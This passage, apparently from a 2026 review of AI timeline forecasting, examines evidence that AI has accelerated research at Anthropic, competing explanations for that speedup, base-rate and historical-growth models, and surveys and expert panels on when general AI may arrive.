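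Anthropic's own estimates were similar, but it did not publish all of them. In a public report in August, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

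### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output per unit of time. The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra estimated how large the uplift at Anthropic would have to be to double the pace of progress. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its unredacted version.

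Her calculation attributes the faster growth in effective compute entirely to better algorithms, because METR says that training computation did not start growing faster. If algorithms and computation each supplied half of the earlier progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the likely range at 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

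Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speedup. Doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

In the last step, Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 to allow for ideas becoming harder to find. Several months of faster progress have used up easy improvements sooner than usual, while the human workforce has grown at about its old rate. AI therefore has to provide a growing uplift just to maintain the faster pace.

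| Quantity | Assumption | Speedup needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's estimate is right and AI is the cause | 2 |
| Algorithmic progress | Training computation grows at its old rate | 2 to 3 |
| Labour, when the speedup began | Labour and experiments matter equally, and experiment compute grows at its old rate | 4 to 9 |
| Labour now | Faster progress has used up easy ideas | About 10 |

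Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, which is different from giving each researcher nine new colleagues. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people.

The result is sensitive to how much labour matters. With the exponent of ½, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes about 6 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. An exponent of 0.7 lowers this to about 4, and an exponent of 0.3 raises it to about 21.

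Cotra's figure is also far above estimates from earlier in the year. *My picture of the present in AI*, which appeared before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, put the speedup of research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by the spring. After the announcement, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold productivity gain very unlikely. Participants in a May survey by METR (2026) reported that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3.

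Kwa (2026) tried to infer the uplift from Anthropic's code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to her result. This is weak confirmation because people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. If both the spring estimates and the figure of 10 are right, the uplift grew about sixfold in roughly half a year. Alternatively, experiment compute may have grown faster than Cotra assumed, or AI may have caused less of the acceleration.

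### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its assessment. They took METR's findings to mean that AI is speeding up overall progress 1.7 times. (Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives nearly the same figure.) That speedup is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

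It was also far ahead of the forecasts they had made with their own model less than three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4% of the simulations had a speedup of at least 1.7 in November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. Now everyone in the group expects it to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

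The group used several simple methods as well as the AI Futures Model.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
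| Davidson's simple model, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

In the straight-line method, progress continues at its recent pace without speeding up again. The two dates in that row depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The method based on ECI points gives December if staff reports of past uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago.

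The group left the AI Futures Model's simulations unchanged but discarded every run that did not match the 1.7-fold speedup. In the median remaining run, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's by September 2026, which is one reason the date is so early. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast became later, because the speedup then grew less after May than in most of the other runs.

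Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model, but here it relies on a small fraction of the runs. A model that gave the current situation such a low probability may be missing something. If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from an improvement in training methods that the model leaves out, the filter would wrongly select runs in which AI is already an excellent researcher. February 2027 is therefore the least reliable date in the table.

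The other dates agree to within about a year, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's data on its own automation, or reports from people who use AI in their work. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who also extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. Todd's projection adds little to the group's case because it uses the same source.

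### Other causes of the acceleration

According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic had the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later. The change is visible in the public ECI alone, and Anthropic's progress looks roughly linear before and after it. We would expect a new training method to cause a lasting shift from one straight line to a steeper one, whereas feedback should produce a curve that keeps getting steeper.

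METR's view of late 2025 is close to this, since it thinks non-AI factors mattered then. It disagrees about what has kept progress fast since, and most of its evidence on that is secret. If nostalgebraist is right, the formula at the start of this section gives no date. The AI Futures Project's straight-line method would still give one, since it doesn't need further acceleration. But that method requires an estimate of how good AI's research taste already is, and a speedup from causes other than AI would be weaker evidence that it is good.

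A gain from reinforcement learning could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth in the time horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027 as that gain ran out.

More than one trend fits the graph of AECI scores. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, redraws the graph with different trend lines. A sudden jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, matches the scores quite well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump could be temporary if Anthropic trained Mythos with more computing power than its usual trend. However, METR is confident that training computation did not cause the acceleration. The unreleased models continued to improve quickly after Mythos, so a jump alone can't explain the data.

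Hiring may have contributed too. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% gives AI too much credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

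software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Multiplying that share by METR's 80% gives AI's share of the total acceleration, 44%.

The same correction would greatly reduce Cotra's figure. If labour and research compute rise together, a 2.5-fold speedup in algorithmic progress needs only a 2.5-fold labour uplift, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, instead of about a 6-fold one. That is much closer to what people reported in the spring. However, Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, not from a record of what it used. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic would have had to buy more or take them from training and customers.

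The date of a takeoff depends more on whether the gains can continue than on who deserves credit for them. AI that helps write better software can do so again within weeks or months. But if each gain also requires a matching increase in chips, progress can't go faster than the company can obtain them.

### Whether the feedback will compound

Full automation of AI research could come soon without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence for shorter timelines, because AI already helps more than he expected and is improving faster. He considers them only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating after full automation with a fixed supply of computing power.

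That depends on a loop with three links. A higher ECI score has to lead to more research labour, more labour has to lead to more total research effort, and more effort has to raise the ECI again. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, since about two years' worth of ECI progress at the old rate seems to have brought a very large increase in labour. He made smaller updates on the other two. He argues that people who doubt that AI caused the speedup should update more on the third, because something must have made progress easier unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster.

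Computing power could become a bottleneck at the second link. In a version of the post from 12 November, Davidson wrote that the evidence ruled out strong bottleneck views, on which extra labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. Six days later, he said only that it counted against the most extreme of these views. He still finds it plausible that computing power will limit the speedup to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers could not discover them without more chips.

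A large uplift could mean that the limit on research speed is close. Suppose that a fixed share of research time is spent waiting for experiments, which AI can't shorten, and that AI speeds up everything else. If waiting takes 20% of the time, research can never go more than five times as fast, and a fourfold uplift makes it 2.5 times as fast. If waiting takes 35%, the limit is 2.9, and reaching 2.5 takes a thirteenfold uplift. At the same observed pace, research could therefore still double in speed with the fourfold uplift but has almost no room left with the thirteenfold one. Cotra's tenfold estimate is alarming if labour can replace computing power, but it would be a sign of an approaching limit if labour can't.

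Some researchers still expect a long wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation is a more demanding milestone than a SAR, so dates for the two aren't directly comparable. But if Anthropic's doubled pace lasted until mid-2040, it would produce as much progress as about 27 years at the old rate. Erdil's median makes sense if full automation requires that much progress, or if bottlenecks slow progress well before then.

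### What would separate these readings

The first thing to watch is whether the AECI slope changes again. According to dprkay, the recent trend is about 29 points a year. The table shows how much the score would rise after October 2026 if feedback followed the hyperbola from METR's central estimate, if the pace stayed the same, and if it returned to its earlier level.

| What happens to the pace | Rise by April 2027 | Rise by July 2027 |
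|---|---|---|
| It keeps accelerating | 19 points | 36 points |
| It stays at the current level | 15 points | 22 points |
| It falls back to the old level | 8 points | 11 points |

By April, acceleration would be hard to distinguish from a steady pace, because a single model's score can be wrong by several points. By July, the difference should be clear if the benchmarks still contain enough problems the models can't solve. The data would have to include scores for unreleased models, because the timing of releases could otherwise hide a change in pace.

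A steeper slope would be evidence against a one-time gain, but it wouldn't show whether labour or computing power had caused the change. To settle that, Anthropic would have to disclose how much computing power its researchers used for experiments before and after the speedup. If that amount had grown only at its old rate, Tadepalli's explanation would fail. METR could also measure uplift without relying on staff's memories by comparing similar projects done with and without the newest internal models.

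OpenAI offers another comparison because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning earlier than Anthropic. Its capability scores should show a second acceleration if AI assistance is speeding up research in general, but not necessarily if Anthropic was catching up on training methods.

To test for a bottleneck, METR would have to measure labour uplift and the pace of progress together. If uplift keeps rising from 10 to 20 or 40 while algorithms improve no faster, progress is limited by something AI can't yet provide. If algorithms keep improving faster with each increase in uplift, on the same computing power, the early dates become much more likely.

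## Forecasting from base rates and past transitions

The forecasts in the last section depend heavily on about a year of data from one company. A forecaster who distrusts such data can ignore how AI works and ask how often similar events have happened before. That frequency is the base rate, and psychologists call this approach the outside view. It works well for everyday projects. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the example of Christmas shopping. People predict their finishing date more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by thinking through this year's plans. Planning in more detail makes their estimates more optimistic and less accurate.

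### Seventy years without success

General AI has never existed, so it has no base rate of its own. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, bases his forecast on the failure to develop it so far. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much labour and computing power went into AI each year and that general AI did not yet exist. His definition of general AI also requires that it cost no more than a human doing the same work.

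In the simplest version, each year is one attempt with a constant but unknown chance of success. If p is the chance assigned to the first year, then after n years without success the chance in the next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

With p at 1/300, the forecaster starts as if they had already seen one success in 300 attempts. Each failure adds one to the number of attempts.

By the start of 2026, there had been 70 failed years, so the chance of general AI in 2026 was 1/370 and the chance of failure was 369/370. The chance of failure is then 370/371 in 2027, and so on up to 378/379 in 2035. When we multiply these ten fractions, everything cancels except 369/379, so the chance of general AI in the decade from 2026 is 10/379, or 2.6%. The same calculation gives a median date around 2395, and each further year of failure moves it two years later.

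The table gives the chance for the same decade with other values of p and other start dates. Around 1650, philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. Computing power comparable to that of the brain first became affordable around 2000.

| Chance assigned to the first year | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.6% | 12.3% | 27.0% |
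| 1/50 | 2.3% | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| 1/100 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1/3000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The top row is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for cases where we know only the record of successes and failures. Davidson rejects it for AI because it would have given researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years, which is higher than ambitious research projects usually have.

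In the lower rows, the start date hardly matters, because someone who expected general AI to take thousands of years learns little from a few decades of failure. Even if the yearly chance starts at 1/300, seventy years of failure lower it only to 1/370. A very low forecast for the next decade must therefore come mostly from pessimism held before the research began.

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. In a second version, Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as an attempt. He assumed that this total grows by 11% a year, against 4.3% for a typical research field, so each calendar year counts as about 2.5 years in a typical field. This increases the number of past failures as well as future attempts, but the chance for the decade from 2026 still rises from 2.6% to about 5%. In a third version, an attempt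 is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run.

Davidson's own results, from 2021, are for general AI by the end of 2036:

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% |

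The central combination gives 30% weight to each kind of attempt and 10% to general AI being impossible. Davidson chose these weights by intuition. The same method gives a 20% chance of general AI by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%.

These calculations leave out all evidence about how close AI is to general AI. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were far from general. As of late 2026, the omission probably makes them too low, since AI already does much of the coding at leading companies. He intended the result as a prior to combine with other evidence. Raising 2.6% to an even chance requires evidence that is 37 times as likely if general AI arrives within the decade as if it does not. Starting from the 1/50 row, a factor of 12 is enough. Measurements of AI's abilities could plausibly be that informative, but the case for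 an early date would then depend on them rather than on the base rate.

### Hanson's growth modes

General AI could also change the economy as much as farming or industry did. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) used those earlier transitions, which can be dated, to forecast the next one. Kremer and Roodman treated economic history as one accelerating curve, but Hanson divided it into periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes. The table gives his preferred estimates.

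| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Became the largest part of the economy | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson also included the growth of the largest animal brains before humans, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Growth under foraging was 152 times as fast. If the next mode speeds up growth by one of these three factors, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

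To estimate when the transition would come, Hanson assumed that the economy doubles a similar number of times in each growth mode. The economy had already doubled more times under industry than under foraging or farming, so those two cases gave past dates, 1976 and 1996. Brain growth gave 2072. Another way of counting doublings gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. The estimated dates span 144 years, although the same few cases put the new doubling time within a factor of two.

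When Hanson fitted the model only to data up to 1900, it gave a doubling time of 6.4 years for industry, almost exactly the later estimate, but put the date at which industry became dominant around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that such models are less reliable for timing than for growth rates. He also drew a takeoff graph in which the transition first becomes noticeable in 2041. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He noted that a transition starting in any other year would look very similar, so the graph's duration is an estimate but its date can be moved.

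Even the doubling time is less certain than a range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks suggests. A simpler version of Hanson's model, which adds the modes together, gives doubling times from 0.05 years (18 days) to four years. In an earlier announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson gave a range of one month to four years and expected the transition within about 50 years.

Growth since then has not matched the preferred model either. If industry was halfway to dominance in 2020, world output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years, but it doubles about every 25. Dividing 25 years by each of Hanson's three factors gives a new doubling time of five to nine weeks, so the forecast is still for extremely fast growth despite this error. But it still depends on the assumption that a fourth mode will come and resemble the others.

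Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* makes a more cautious argument that doesn't depend on a model of growth modes. It argues that growth has sped up greatly over history, and that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another acceleration. This makes a transition plausible but doesn't indicate when it would happen.

### Sudden jumps in past technologies

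A technology can also arrive early because it suddenly moves ahead of its trend. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts measured how often this happened in 38 trends, from bridge spans to the power of explosives. It expressed each jump in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and normally rises by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

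By this measure, 20 of the 38 trends had a jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Many of these jumps came from patchy data. If we count only clear breaks from a well-defined trend, 12 trends (32%) had a jump of at least a hundred years, and ten events caused all of these jumps. Nuclear weapons put the power of explosives about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of short messages 2,085 years ahead.

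AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 of these large, clear jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. This is a loose upper bound for trends in general, because the group looked for technologies likely to have jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count on the forum LessWrong, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. In a comment, its author supposed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 8% of all 50.

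The method's results also depend on which curve the investigators extend. The Great Eastern, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic trend implied that ships would become infinitely large within roughly the following decade.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition errors, had a jump of more than ten years. But ten years is far too coarse a threshold for AI today. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, a one-year jump multiplies it by seven, which would matter a great deal to a forecaster but wouldn't count in this study. At that rate, a ten-year jump would take Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from about five hours to more than 600,000 work-years.

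Some jumps came from steady progress that had not yet been useful. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of aircraft, which got faster for years before they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. When they could, in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liners. Someone who had followed aircraft speed and range, instead of the record for crossing the Atlantic, could have anticipated the jump. Similarly, an AI forecaster may learn more from the abilities an automated researcher would need than from how much research AI does today.

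A jump is also a reason to refit the trend. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. Fast progress may therefore continue after a jump, although Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Hanson's reply

People did the inventing in every growth mode since foraging began. Yudkowsky objects that a pattern produced by human researchers may fail once the researchers are machines. He bases this on the Lucas critique, an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976.

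Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. They had observed it while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect higher inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas argued that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model the behaviour that produces such patterns instead of extending the patterns.

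Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Suppose human engineers double computing speed every 18 months. If the engineers ran on the chips they design, the doublings would speed up as in Solomonoff's example, and computing speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't trust the 36-month figure, but he does think progress would speed up. Engineers who thought a million times as fast as people would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he finds it implausible that they would still need 18 months for the next generation of chips.

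Hanson had already answered this kind of argument in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He wrote that new theories are easy to invent and we can only test them on familiar cases, so "far is just the wrong place to try new things". In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence your abstractions*, he defended the concepts of growth economics, arguing that thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. By contrast, Yudkowsky's argument relies on the underlying difficulty of improving chips, which nobody can measure directly.

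Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's model of an economy run by software copies of human brains allowed for more workers but not for faster, larger or better-designed minds. Hanson replied to a draft of the 2013 paper that modellers usually have to leave out important factors, and that doing so doesn't mean they consider those factors negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this in general but argued that these omissions all make the forecast too slow.

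Yudkowsky is probably right about the direction. METR's finding that AI has already sped up research at Anthropic, if correct, is an early example of the change he describes. But he says his model makes only vague qualitative predictions, so it can't give a better number than Hanson's doubling time. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for the period after machines take over research, where Hanson's figures are most precise. Until then, people do most of the work and the historical record is a better guide, but it barely narrows down the start date.

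### Choosing a comparison class

Any base rate depends on which past events count as similar. Davidson used four comparison classes to choose p. With a start date of 1956, they give different chances of general AI arriving in the decade from 2026.

| Comparison class | Chance for the first year | Chance for the decade from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
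| Transformative technologies under development in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant. It includes 11 successful research efforts, with a median length of 75 years, but leaves out the fields that failed, and he tries to correct for this in his conservative estimate. Mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble general AI the least. The limit for transformative developments assumes that only two have ever happened. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and favours a p between 1/1000 and 1/100.

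Other people's choices of reference class differ far more. Yudkowsky notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the arrival of superintelligence with the recent history of Moore's law, while Hanson compared it with the beginnings of farming and industry. An online commenter grouped it with beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which have come true. Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" and sees no way to settle it, because each side claims that the others should simply accept its answer. People who disagree about causes can at least check their theories against evidence.

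*The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue about this problem, suggests checking whether the past cases have similar causes to the new one. Christmas shopping is much the same from year to year, and textbooks run late for much the same reasons each time. But someone who always finishes shopping a day before Christmas shouldn't expect to finish a first textbook a day before its deadline.

By that test, Davidson's first class is a reasonable guide to AI research done by humans, and the commenter's class is a poor one because prophecies fail for reasons that have little to do with engineering. But Davidson's class stops being useful when AI does the research, because none of the 11 research efforts in it could use its own unfinished product to do the remaining work, as AI companies now can.

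## Surveys of researchers, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Forecasters who build models or choose comparison classes still rely on judgement for their most important inputs. A survey asks people for a date directly. The answer depends on whom the organisers ask, how they word the question and how they combine the replies. Rewording the question alone can move the date by decades.

The organisers also have to specify a milestone, because the events people have in mind when they talk about timelines could be years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several, including the arrival of an AI with particular abilities, its first effects on the physical world, the moment AI takes over AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

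### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, the group that studied sudden jumps in past technologies, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at selected leading conferences and journals (two venues through 2022, six since). In 2023, it contacted about 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be more likely than others to reply. Many respondents receive $50 for taking part, but nothing extra for an accurate forecast.

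Some respondents say when they expect high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others say when they expect full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions are about what machines could do, whether or not employers use them. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

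| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts released the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in September 2026. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) writes that the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, and that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026.

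A low response rate matters only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In 2023, AI Impacts found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average, and that they expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Correcting for this would probably make the forecast date earlier by less than two years, which is small compared with the effects of question wording.

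The forecast date for AI to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the following year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. But Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. The combined 2023 forecasts are also inconsistent, because respondents expected AI to do every task in 24 years but to solve long-standing problems in mathematics in 27. Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps no respondent contradicted themselves.

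### Tasks and occupations

High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines could then do every occupation too, and full automation of labour should come no later. Yet the researchers surveyed put it 77 years later in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of people.

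Grace and colleagues don't know why answers about tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. They may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, although the question told them not to.

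The order of the questions may also matter. Before estimating when all labour would be automated, respondents gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Someone who has just thought of a difficult case will probably give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. If so, the later date reflects more thought about the obstacles, but possibly too much attention to one of them.

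A 2019 survey suggests that people pay little attention to the scope of a definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the survey, in which 296 researchers estimated when machines would collectively be able to do *almost all* economically relevant tasks. Machines should reach that point before they can do every task, perhaps many years before. Yet the researchers' combined forecast reached 50% in 2060, about the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which asked about every task. By contrast, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" added most of a century to the forecast.

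### Years and probabilities

AI Impacts asks each question about dates in two ways. Half the respondents give the years by which they think a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half give the chance that it will arrive within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with settled beliefs would give the same forecast either way. In 2023, however, respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

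One plausible reason is that people asked to name a year for a 90% chance must accept that such a year exists, while people asked for a probability within the next ten years can express doubt with a low number. Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups, whose dates were 2040 and 2057.

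### Combining the answers

AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, which gives that person's probability for every year. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year and reports the year when the average reaches 50%.

An average of probabilities can differ greatly from a typical answer. Suppose three people put the chance of full automation by 2036 at 60%, 5% and 1%. The average is 22%, although two of the three think it very unlikely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, reports median answers of a 10% chance of full automation of labour within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. The combined forecast reached 10% in about 20 years, probably in part because a minority expected it early.

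The fitted curves also add information that respondents did not give. If a respondent puts the chance at 7% within 10 years, 13% within 20 and 30% within 50, the curve reaches 50% almost a century from now, even though the respondent gave no estimate beyond 50 years. A gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, so it cannot represent the view that full automation may never happen.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reporting a single year. It treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two measurements of the same thing and combines them, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a better summary than the median for either question, though it still doesn't show how much individuals disagree. In *2022 AI expert survey results*, a plot of the respondents' individual curves covers nearly every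 combination of year and probability. Few researchers seem to realise how much they disagree, since only 10% in 2023 thought that their view of the date differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A survey respondent may spend only a minute on a question. To get more careful answers, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments on world events, and 80 experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts and in mixed teams.

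The organisers offered prizes for accurate short-range forecasts and for persuasive written arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so for long-range questions the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives forecasters a reason to look for arguments that would convince well-informed people, but also a reason to stay close to the expected consensus.

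The median superforecaster gave general AI a 21% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100, with arrival defined as Nick Bostrom affirming that it existed. Months of discussion did little to bring the views of superforecasters and AI experts closer together. The median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert with about 3%.

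### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey of the general public and of experts, including computer scientists and economists. Superforecasters also take part. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can tell whether an average moved because people changed their minds or because different people answered. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

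That spring, LEAP also asked about general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The question resolves when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that such a system exists.

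The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, an even chance of happening by 2050. The superforecasters' figures were 80% and 2047. Both years are medians that assume the event happens, so the experts' overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or about 40%. They put a quarter of the conditional probability after 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

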